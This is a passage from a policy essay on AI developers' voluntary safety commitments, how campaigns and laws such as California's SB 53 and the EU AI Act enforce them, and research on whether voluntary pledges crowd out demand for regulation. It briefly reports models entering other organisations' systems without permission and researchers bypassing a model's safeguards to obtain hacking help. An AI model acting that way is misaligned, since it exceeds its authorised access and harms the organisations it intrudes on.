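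An index of this kind can put pressure on companies that promise very little, which campaigners cannot do by accusing them of breaking promises. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral received lower grades because they had no published safety framework. Mistral had also failed to keep a promise, because it had agreed to produce a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments.

The experts were harshest about companies backing away from pledges to pause if their models came too close to a danger threshold. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such pledges. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic received the best grades for its framework and overall. Headlines about an index tend to report who came first, so a company can weaken an important promise and still get good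 publicity if its rivals score lower.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the experts are known for their concern about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Experts with other views might have graded more leniently or disagreed about what matters most. Mistral objected that the method penalises models like its own, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls.

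A second rating reached similar conclusions. According to a 2025 Future of Life Institute newsletter, the non-profit SaferAI found weak or very weak risk management at all twelve companies it assessed, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But the two ratings aren't independent on safety frameworks, because the July 2026 index assessed those using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

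Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that five of the nine had answered it, whereas the first edition had attracted little interest. Answering a survey is a small concession, and xAI, which had answered recent editions, did not answer this one. Tegmark may well be right about the internal discussions, but outsiders cannot check.

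The index also showed a limit to what PauseAI had asked of Google. The campaigners wanted a model to count as deployed once the public can use it, but a developer's staff may use it long before that. OpenAI was the only company that told the institute how outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. As developers hand more of their own research to AI agents, a definition of deployment tied to public release will miss more of the risk.

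### When companies rewrite their promises

Companies revised most of the leading safety frameworks at least once in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Campaigners can at least check whether it made the announcement.

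The following month, Anthropic made a smaller change about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with third-level safeguards. It narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, so the release did not have to meet the earlier standard.

The largest revision came in February 2026, with the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy's promise to pause applied regardless of what competitors did. According to the Future of Life Institute's experts, under the new version Anthropic will consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors are doing.

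Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It also said that a company might be unable to meet the old policy's strictest requirements alone, and that governments had been slow to act.

Google gives a related reason. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026 states that some of its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The September 2025 version contained the same passage. The institute's experts concluded that Google had in effect voided the promises to pause that earlier versions of the framework contained. They made a similar criticism of Meta, which replaced its framework in April 2026.

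The companies' argument has some force, because the world might be no safer if a pause by Anthropic merely sent its customers to xAI. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the original promise in 2023, and the promise was valuable largely because it did not depend on other developers. If every developer will stop only when the others do, each can wait for the rest. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the Future of Life Institute's experts, went further in the institute's summary, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", although none of the frameworks is worded that way.

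Some revisions added useful commitments. Google's framework now covers manipulation and the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review of some of them. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role. Outsiders will learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than they did under the old policy. But because a promise to consider something is very difficult to break, they will find it harder to accuse the company of a breach.

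The institute stopped collecting evidence in June, before the developers' appeals for a slower pace. Since then Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals. The delay shows the company will sometimes slow down alone, though it chose the delay's length and timing itself.

### What happens to companies that campaigners target

Researchers have studied protests and boycotts against other industries for decades. Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2007) used newspaper reports to identify protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990, then compared each company's share price in the days around a protest with the price expected from overall market movements. Targeted companies lost value on average, but at most about 1 per cent. The loss was larger when the protest received more coverage and when it concerned workers or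 consumers, and smaller for companies that had already been in the news a great deal.

This is not especially encouraging for protests about AI safety. The large developers are in the news every day, and most investors think less about the risk of a future catastrophe than about a strike or a dangerous product. A fall of half a per cent would take billions of dollars off the value of Google's parent company, but its shares often move by more than that on an ordinary day. A fall in the share price also shows only that investors noticed, not that the company changed its conduct.

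Research on boycotts comes closer to measuring what companies do. In his 2013 summary, *Can Citizen Campaigns and Voluntary Standards Make Businesses Socially Responsible?*, Brayden King reported that about a quarter of boycotts with some national coverage led to a public concession. The companies most vulnerable to reputational damage were the most likely to give in. That rate is respectable for groups with no legal power, but it leaves out boycotts without national coverage, most of which probably achieved less.

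Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Brayden King (2013) examined 221 boycotts between 1990 and 2005 and counted how often the targeted companies publicised their own good works. The companies did so more after a boycott began, especially when it attracted a lot of attention. The good works often had nothing to do with the complaint. A firm accused of using sweatshops, for example, might give more to charity at home. An AI developer that has failed to publish its test results could similarly announce a grant for safety research. The grant might be useful, but the results would still be unpublished.

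Campaigners also choose their targets strategically. David Baron and Daniel Diermeier (2007) analysed this choice with a mathematical model. In it, an activist group makes a demand, threatens harm if the company refuses, and offers a reward, such as public praise, if it agrees. A group with limited money does best to pick a company that it can hurt and that can comply fairly cheaply. Companies know this, so some improve their conduct in advance to avoid being targeted.

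King adds that journalists prefer stories about large, famous companies, which are not always the worst offenders. The AI campaigns partly fit this pattern. PauseAI demonstrated against Google DeepMind, which the Future of Life Institute's experts ranked third of nine, while the companies with failing grades received less attention. Location was part of the reason. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too but had concentrated on Google DeepMind because its headquarters are in London.

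### Whether publicity caused the changes

Campaigners can point to several improvements that followed their complaints, above all Google's fuller reporting on Gemini 3 Pro. But these successes are hard to interpret, because campaigners may have chosen companies that were already likely to improve. Suppose, for illustration, that publicity has no effect and that four of ten companies are already likely to improve their reports. If campaigners target those four and three improve, the campaign will seem to have succeeded in three of four cases. A group that wants donations and volunteers also has reason to publicise its successes more than its failures.

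The record of campaigns could also be biased the other way and understate the effect of publicity. If a company publishes its test results on time because it saw what happened to Google, there is no campaign against it and nobody counts its compliance as a success.

Comparing targeted companies with untargeted ones is a weak test of whether publicity works, because there are very few companies to compare. Suppose campaigners chose five of the nine companies in the index at random, and four of those five improved, against one of the other four. If publicity had no effect, chance alone would still produce a result at least this favourable one time in six. The companies also watch and copy one another, so the untargeted companies would not be a clean comparison group.

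The Gemini case shows how little a single comparison can establish about whether public pressure works. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. Google also took 22 days to publish its first model card, which came out more than two months before PauseAI's protest and over four months before the letter. Critical press coverage may have led Google to publish sooner, but the company had already said it would publish a card at the full launch, so it might have done the same if nobody had complained.

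Industries with more companies or factories provide better evidence. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse (2010) studied campaigns in the 1990s against sweatshops in Indonesia that supplied brands such as Nike. They found that real wages rose much more after the campaigns at the kinds of factory that activists targeted than at other factories. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel (2010) studied the expansion of a commercial rating of companies' environmental records. Companies that received a poor first rating later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. These studies make it plausible that publicity could change AI developers' conduct too, though wages and emissions are much easier to measure than the quality of a safety test.

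Because there are so few AI developers, researchers could compare individual promises instead of companies. A campaign group that has found forty apparent breaches could publicise twenty chosen at random, and record in advance what would count as a correction. If companies corrected many more of the publicised breaches than the others within six months, publicity would be the likely reason. Companies might also correct the other twenty once they realised someone was checking, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The group would also have to keep quiet about the unpublicised breaches for six months, which may be hard to justify if any of them were dangerous.

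Company records and interviews with staff would help with past cases. In a study described by Wang and colleagues, Kogen (2024) examined a ranking of technology firms' respect for users' rights, using internal documents from the organisation that publishes it and interviews with people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the ranking gave campaigners clear information that they could use and the press would report. Similar work on AI developers, using the companies' own records, could examine when a company decided to change and what reasons its staff gave at the time. If Google's records showed that, before the protest and the letter, it had already planned to give Gemini 3 Pro to the British institute, PauseAI's claim to some of the credit would be much weaker.

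## Whether voluntary action weakens the demand for law

Campaigners who persuade a company to publish its safety tests may also make a law requiring the tests less likely. Someone who reads that Google has improved its reports could reasonably conclude that the problem is being dealt with. If enough people think so, support for binding rules falls, an effect called the crowding out of regulation.

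The same news could also strengthen the demand for a law. When a company spends money guarding against a danger, people have reason to believe that the danger is real and that companies can afford to guard against it. A law then looks more necessary and less expensive.

In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) mention a version of this argument from the economist Vincenzo Denicolò, in which a firm does more than the law requires in the hope of bringing about a tougher law that would hurt its rivals.

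Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule would do 10 worth of good per firm, but the regulator can't tell whether the technology it requires costs 5 or 20. If both are equally likely, the expected cost is 12.5, which exceeds the benefit, so the regulator does nothing. A firm that knows the cost is 5 then adopts the technology voluntarily. It expects to gain 8 in extra business from a rule while its rivals catch up, leaving it 3 ahead. If the cost were 20, it would lose 12. The regulator can therefore take the firm's action as evidence that the technology is cheap, and impose the rule.

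This works only if some rivals have not yet acted, because a rule gives no firm an advantage once the whole industry has adopted the measures it requires. The share of an industry taking part also mattered a great deal in the best-known experiments on crowding out.

### Breadth and depth

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with three groups that might demand environmental rules: activists, voters and government officials. The activists were 2,374 people affiliated with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed petitions. The researchers also surveyed 1,708 members of the public and two groups of officials, of 923 and 608 people.

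The experiments covered six environmental issues. Respondents rated their support, from 0 to 100, for possible rules such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink or a complete ban on neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. The researchers varied what they told people about the breadth of voluntary action by firms (all the firms in the industry or half of them) and its depth (a large step or a small one). They tested every combination of breadth and depth, so they could measure the effect of each separately.

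Among the Audubon affiliates, support for regulation averaged 69 at baseline.

| Voluntary action described | Average support | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, deep action | 49 | −20 |
| All firms, shallow action | 55 | −14 |
| Half the firms, deep action | 66 | −3 |
| Half the firms, shallow action | 67 | −2 |

Raising participation from half the firms to all of them lowered support by a further 17 points if the action was deep and 12 if it was shallow. Making the action deep instead of shallow lowered support by only 6 points when all firms took part and by 1 when half did.

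The total environmental benefit can't easily explain this pattern. Suppose that deep action cuts each firm's pollution by 40 per cent and shallow action by 20 per cent. If half of an industry's equally polluting firms take deep action, total pollution falls by 20 per cent, the same as if all of them take shallow action. Yet the Audubon affiliates' support fell by 3 points in one case and 14 in the other.

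A more likely explanation is that when half the firms have done nothing, a law still has the obvious purpose of making them do their share. When every firm has joined, people who want a law have to argue that the commitments are too weak or that firms will break them. Anyone can understand that every firm has signed, but few people know enough to judge whether the commitments are demanding.

Malhotra and colleagues found that relatively modest voluntary programmes made activists, voters and officials less inclined to seek strict rules, and that the effect was strongest when the whole industry took part. The officials' reaction may matter most, because a legislator who believes an industry has dealt with a problem can drop a bill even if most voters still want it.

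The activists' reaction is more surprising, because people affiliated with a conservation group should be among the hardest to satisfy with a small voluntary step. But their support for regulation was fairly high to start with, so it had plenty of room to fall.

In the Audubon figures, a shallow promise from every firm had an effect of 14 points, compared with 20 for a deep one, presumably at much lower cost. An industry that wants to avoid a strict law might therefore do well to adopt an easy standard, even one that weakens a club's label, because every firm can accept it.

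To prevent a law, however, the industry needs nearly every firm to take part, and a single company can do little by itself. Malhotra and colleagues regard this as a limit on private regulation as a political strategy. Free-riding is also a problem, since firms that refuse to sign still benefit if a law is prevented. The experiments compared participation by half an industry with participation by all of it, so they don't show whether people would treat nine firms out of ten as a whole industry or as an industry with an obvious offender.

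### Limits of the experiments

The respondents judged situations that the researchers described to them. Outside an experiment, people may never hear about an industry's promise, so the results overstate the effect of a promise that hardly anyone notices. Those who do hear about it usually hear from its critics too, and may doubt that the companies will keep it.

Giving a rating between 0 and 100 also takes almost no effort. Someone whose rating falls from 69 to 55 may still vote the same way, and an activist whose rating doesn't change may stop writing to legislators and move on to an industry that has done less.

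Malhotra and colleagues themselves call the proposed rules draconian. A person might favour a total ban while companies do nothing but prefer a milder law once companies have acted. Support for the ban would then fall, even though that person still wanted regulation. The results are therefore better evidence of how strict a law people want than of whether they want one.

People also answered more than one question of this kind, so they might have noticed what changed between questions and adjusted their answers. But if repetition alone produced the effect, it should have appeared again when other researchers asked each person repeated questions, and it mostly did not.

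### Attempts to repeat the result

That later work is *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* by Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), where "ESG" means environmental, social and governance. They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using real companies and real pledges. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

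Their first experiment was about Coca-Cola and laws that make customers pay a deposit on plastic bottles. Some participants read about the company's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Separately, some learned that Coca-Cola supported a deposit bill, some learned that it opposed one, and some learned nothing about its position. Both statements were true, because the company had supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others.

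The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. Participants who read about them thought Coca-Cola was more moral and credible, but were no more likely to follow its advice on the bill. Improving its reputation through voluntary action may therefore give a company less influence over public opinion on legislation than it hopes or its critics fear.

Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment so that opinion should change easily. They chose neonicotinoid insecticides as the issue, partly because few people have firm views on them and partly because Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out on this issue. They described Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these insecticides, and added support from the environmental group Friends of the Earth to make the efforts more believable. They also gave every participant arguments against regulation,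 so that nobody would feel awkward about opposing it.

Support for regulation was about 3 points higher among participants who read about Walmart than among those who did not. When the researchers compared the same people before and after reading, support rose by about 5 points. Kim and colleagues consider both differences too small to matter much.

The small total effect reflected two larger, opposing effects. Participants who read about Walmart thought the company less likely to oppose a law, a belief associated with more support for regulation. But they also thought the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support. Both predictions at the start of this section may therefore be right about how people reason, even though their effects largely cancel out.

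The Walmart result does not contradict the Audubon figures, because it concerns one large retailer rather than an industry. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test with action by a whole industry. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant result.

It is unclear why the gap is so large. The fall of 20 points was among Audubon affiliates, whereas Kim and colleagues recruited people to resemble the American population. But the earlier researchers had found crowding out among the public too, so the choice of participants can't fully explain the gap. Americans may also have grown used to corporate pledges, and people who already assume that companies are doing something learn little from being told so.

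Kim and colleagues conclude that there is little substance to the criticism that voluntary efforts *necessarily* crowd out support for regulation. That is fair, but the criticism would still matter if voluntary efforts crowded out support only when an entire industry acted together and people believed it.

Dana and Nadler also found that voluntary action can increase support for a law. In their two studies of announced changes in corporate practice, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, the effect depended on people's politics. Kim and colleagues, reviewing earlier research on commitments by individual firms, describe a moderate increase that was clearest among conservatives. This makes sense if conservatives worry that regulation harms business, because a company that has already made the change has given good evidence that it can operate under the rule. Dana and Nadler suggest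 that legislators could use such companies' endorsements when they explain a bill to the public.

### Whether people have to believe the promise

Switzerland provided a more realistic setting, because its citizens were going to vote in a national referendum on making Swiss companies answerable for harm to human rights and the environment abroad. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) reports an experiment there with 1,564 people. About 60 per cent initially supported state intervention. Voluntary action by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

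In the actual vote in November 2020, 50.7 per cent of voters backed the proposal, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. With one percentage point less support, the campaigners would have lost their popular majority too, so even a small effect from companies' promises can matter. The result doesn't show what effect those promises had.

NRP 73 (2021), a summary from the Swiss research programme that included this work, adds that substantive efforts by firms can reduce support for regulation, but support is unlikely to change if someone accuses the firms of greenwashing (making themselves look greener than they are). If that applies elsewhere, campaigners who expose weak promises also help preserve the demand for law.

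*Global Markets, Corporate Assurances, and the Legitimacy of State Intervention* (Amengual and Bartley, 2022) reports an American experiment in which 4,489 adults read scenarios about problems such as forced labour and toxic pollution in the manufacture of imported goods. Each scenario combined a product, a problem, a statement from an advocacy group and a statement from companies, with the details varied at random. Companies' promises of reform made state intervention seem less important to people across the political spectrum, whether or not the promises were credible.

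*Exploitation, Corporate Responsibility, or State Regulation?* (2022), a summary by the American Sociological Association, reports that companies weakened demand for state intervention only when they assured people that relevant reforms were under way. Statements about ethics, charity or community did not have this effect. Advocacy groups were less persuasive. Accusing companies of greed made people think state intervention more important, but none of the groups' arguments worked on conservatives, who reacted badly to being told that the state should have a larger role.

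Amengual and Bartley suggest that people may accept a company's assurance without trusting the company, because they want somebody to deal with a distant problem and the company can. The Swiss and American findings on credibility are difficult to reconcile. The Swiss study measured support for a proposal, while the American study measured the perceived importance of intervention. Swiss respondents were also facing a real referendum, so they had more reason to ask whether a promise was credible.

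People's general view of business and government may also matter. Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, surveyed 1,677 Swiss adults about peat, plastic packaging, pension investments and clothing. Those who thought that companies and the state generally help each other solve environmental problems were more favourable to self-regulation. Those who thought that one hinders the other tended to want either companies or the state in charge. Because the study was a survey of existing opinions rather than an experiment, other differences between the groups could explain this pattern. But it suggests that an industry promise would weaken demand for law most among people who see companies and the state as alternatives.

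These experiments suggest that crowding out is a real possibility, most likely when a whole industry promises something concrete. Its size is uncertain, with estimates for industry-wide action ranging from zero to 20 points. All the experiments concern the environment or labour conditions, where people can at least picture the harm.

### The closest evidence on AI

The closest AI experiment to this question tested messages about the technology rather than promises by its developers. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans material that presented AI's effect on the environment as either good or bad. The positive version made people more optimistic, lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies. Reassurance about AI can therefore reduce the demand for rules, at least just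 after people read it. A safety commitment is a less straightforward form of reassurance because it has to mention the danger it is meant to prevent.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, people who thought AI very risky were more likely to support regulating it, as were people who knew more about it. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference. If these patterns reflect cause and effect, a voluntary commitment that weakened the demand for law would probably do so by making AI seem less dangerous, not by making its developers seem more trustworthy.

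### The White House Accord

The Accord of September 2026 resembles the shallow, industry-wide promise in the Audubon experiment, because all the major American developers signed it and may have had to do little extra. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, but a voter who read the Infosecurity Magazine headline *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* could easily have thought the six signatories were the entire industry.

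The studies suggest different effects for the Accord. It promises definite steps, and Amengual and Bartley found that assurances of reform reduce the demand for intervention even when they are not credible. But it has no penalties, and in Switzerland only credible promises had much effect. President Trump's sponsorship may not have helped either. The Los Angeles Times reported that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his performance on AI in an AP-NORC poll taken just before the signing.

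The executives did not present the Accord as a complete answer. According to The National's *Trump, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk try to calm voter fears* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the measures good steps and added, "The idea isn't that this is the only thing that we will ever do." People who take this seriously have less reason to stop demanding a law.

Polls from those weeks found strong support for binding rules, but they don't show how the public reacted to the Accord. Even the Quinnipiac results that Claims Journal reported after the signing, in *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), came from interviews conducted before it.

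Repeating the same poll a month later would not have settled the matter either, because it would not have shown how support would have changed without the Accord. Suppose 80 per cent of people supported a law both before and after the Accord. Without the Accord, support might have risen to 88 per cent, in which case the Accord lowered it by 8 points, or dropped to 72 per cent as the election made AI a more partisan subject, in which case the Accord raised it by 8.

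Support could well have changed without the Accord. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. In June, 74 per cent of the voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute already expected AI to become a more important political issue. Nobody can separate the Accord's effect from the effects of other events at the time.

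Comparing people who had heard of the Accord with people who had not would be worse. People who follow AI news know more about AI, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who know more already favour regulation more. The comparison would probably make the Accord seem to have increased support for a law even if it had no effect.

A survey experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents about the Accord, then ask everyone about several possible laws, from compulsory testing to a halt on the most advanced models. To test the effects of breadth and credibility separately, they could tell some of the informed group that two large companies had declined to sign, and others that the Accord has no penalties. This would measure the immediate effect of hearing about the Accord, but not the effect of weeks of news coverage and argument.

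The range of laws matters because the polls and the environmental experiments asked about different kinds of rule. Malhotra and colleagues asked about severe measures, whereas pollsters mostly asked about independent testing, which the developers say they accept. Crowding out could reduce support for a compulsory pause without reducing support for compulsory testing. In American states, modest AI laws have succeeded and demanding ones have failed. This could be because voluntary frameworks made mild laws easier to pass and strict ones harder, but lobbying could produce the same result.

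### When crowding out does harm

Weaker support for a law does not necessarily reduce safety. Egorov and Harstad assume in their model that voluntary measures can be cheaper to run than public ones. Dana and Nadler point out that the benefits of voluntary measures depend on firms making a genuine effort, and may still be smaller than those of government regulation.

Another set of invented figures illustrates how much the effect of a voluntary promise depends on whether companies keep it. Suppose a strict law would prevent 50 units of harm and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, so it prevents 20 on average. A voluntary promise would prevent 10 if no law passes. Even if the promise lowers the law's chance of passing, the public is better off with it as long as that chance stays above 25 per cent. If companies do only half of what they promised, the chance has to stay above a third. If they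 do nothing, any fall in the law's chance of passing leaves the public worse off.

The public may not have to choose between voluntary action and law. In related Swiss research described by NRP 73, citizens were willing to give policy makers substantial powers alongside voluntary action, including public reporting and early triggers for regulation. They accepted a weaker government mandate if more people had a part in designing the policy. With a trigger, a government would agree in advance what counts as failure and what rule would follow. People satisfied with the companies' promise could then stop paying attention without losing the prospect of a law, provided that officials were willing to act when the trigger was met.

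## Legal force and threat behind AI companies' commitments

A government can support a company's voluntary promise by threatening to act if the company breaks it, fining the company for breaking it, or setting a legal minimum and leaving the company free to promise more. In 2026 the Trump administration relied mainly on threats, California could fine developers that broke their own published frameworks, and the European Union had set a minimum.

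### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite drew a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the wide base, where the regulator does most of its work, it tries to persuade firms to comply. If a firm refuses, the regulator sends a formal warning. It can then impose a civil fine, bring a criminal prosecution, suspend the firm's licence and, at the top, revoke it. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

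Persuasion costs regulators little and doesn't antagonise firms that would have complied willingly. Unwilling firms listen because they know they will face penalties if they don't. This requires penalties of every size, because firms know that a regulator that can only close them down will rarely do so over a small breach.

Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same idea to whole industries. A government first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it can try "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and the state punishes breaches. Ordinary regulation, which sets the same rules for every firm, comes later.

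Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that when a risk is catastrophic, a regulator may not have time to climb the enforcement pyramid from persuasion to penalties, and may have to start near the top. They added that firms often respond less to the regulator than to competitors or their own culture. Both points apply to AI, since a developer's first serious failure could be disastrous, and developers watch their rivals closely.

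Political scientists also argue that self-regulation works under the threat of state intervention. An industry that expects a law will write its own rules to prevent or soften it, as the firm does in Egorov and Harstad's model. But the industry has to believe the threat. Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse, who study weak states, point out that a country most needs self-regulation when its government can't make rules, but such a government can't make a credible threat either. A strong state with a deadlocked legislature has a similar problem.

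### The threats of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asks for cooperation without threatening penalties. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

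The order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security argued that the order couldn't lawfully have done so anyway, because it invoked no statute that would allow licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department took the much harsher step of applying export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

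The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with it first.

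The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's advanced AI models on 30 June, after the company agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This threat gave Anthropic a much more immediate reason to comply than the possibility of a new law.

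The threat may have influenced other companies too. On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic, and that the programme is voluntary in name only. This seems likely, although OpenAI had agreed to government reviews before the controls on Anthropic began.

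Criticism also came from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order an involuntary approval system labelled as voluntary.

The government had almost no enforcement options between asking for cooperation and shutting down a product. No federal law let officials issue a formal warning or a modest fine, so they went from a request to a shutdown within hours.

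Other developers also had little chance to learn from the case. The department negotiated its agreement with Anthropic privately, and the government's rulebook for frontier models was still secret in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

A threat gives a company reason to keep a promise only if the punishment is for breaking it. The department published no finding that Anthropic had broken a promise. The Pentagon had also been in a legal dispute with Anthropic for months, so rivals could have concluded that staying friendly with the administration mattered more than safety.

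The Atlantic Council proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model, make a written finding of broad and continuing harm before it acts, and let emergency orders expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing them. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if what they share can get their models shut down. Threats of a shutdown could therefore weaken the voluntary testing they are meant to support.

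### Fines for breaking a published promise

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days of making it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

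New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down. Illinois passed its own frontier safety law, Senate Bill 315, in 2026.

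The California law comes close to enforced self-regulation, because companies write rules that the state can punish them for breaking. But no agency has to approve the rules first. The risk of a fine also gives companies good reason to promise less in their frameworks or word them more loosely.

A company can also keep its legal document separate from its more ambitious promises. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as evidence that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The reason may be innocent, since a company may want to experiment with stricter rules without risking a fine each time it changes them. Either way, breaking the stricter policy may not break the California law. But the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements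 about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, which may cover some claims made outside the framework.

The fines are small for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, which takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The laws probably affect the largest developers more by making breaches easier to discover, through incident reports and employees' complaints, and by letting an attorney general declare publicly that a company broke its commitments.

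Consumer law also covers some promises. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, including misleading claims that are likely to affect customers' decisions. The Federal Trade Commission has used the act for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even when no law required them to have a policy. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 by accepting an order about its future conduct. The commission later accused Facebook of violating the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

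A similar case against an AI developer would be harder to win. The commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, few of whom have read a safety framework. It also usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Investors may have a better claim, because securities law prohibits public companies from misleading them about important matters. Anthropic now has public shareholders.

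### Europe's legal minimum

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

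The duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation in California.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, report to the Commission on each model the chapter covers, and in most cases have outsiders evaluate the model. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that don't sign must still comply and show it in some other way.

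Free-riding is therefore less of a problem than it was with the Seoul commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still has to meet the legal minimum for any model it offers in Europe.

The effect of the minimum depends on how well the Commission can check compliance. A developer can satisfy a requirement to assess risks with a weak assessment if officials lack the staff or expertise to notice.

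### The case for more law

Amodei used to favour lighter rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained that when Anthropic was considering what rules to support in 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have created useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois.

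By June, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify regulating AI much as the government regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government would be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks.

In November, he also asked for rules on what companies do before they release a model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes his five principles for legislation:

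- Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outsiders they authorise, would test and audit the models. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
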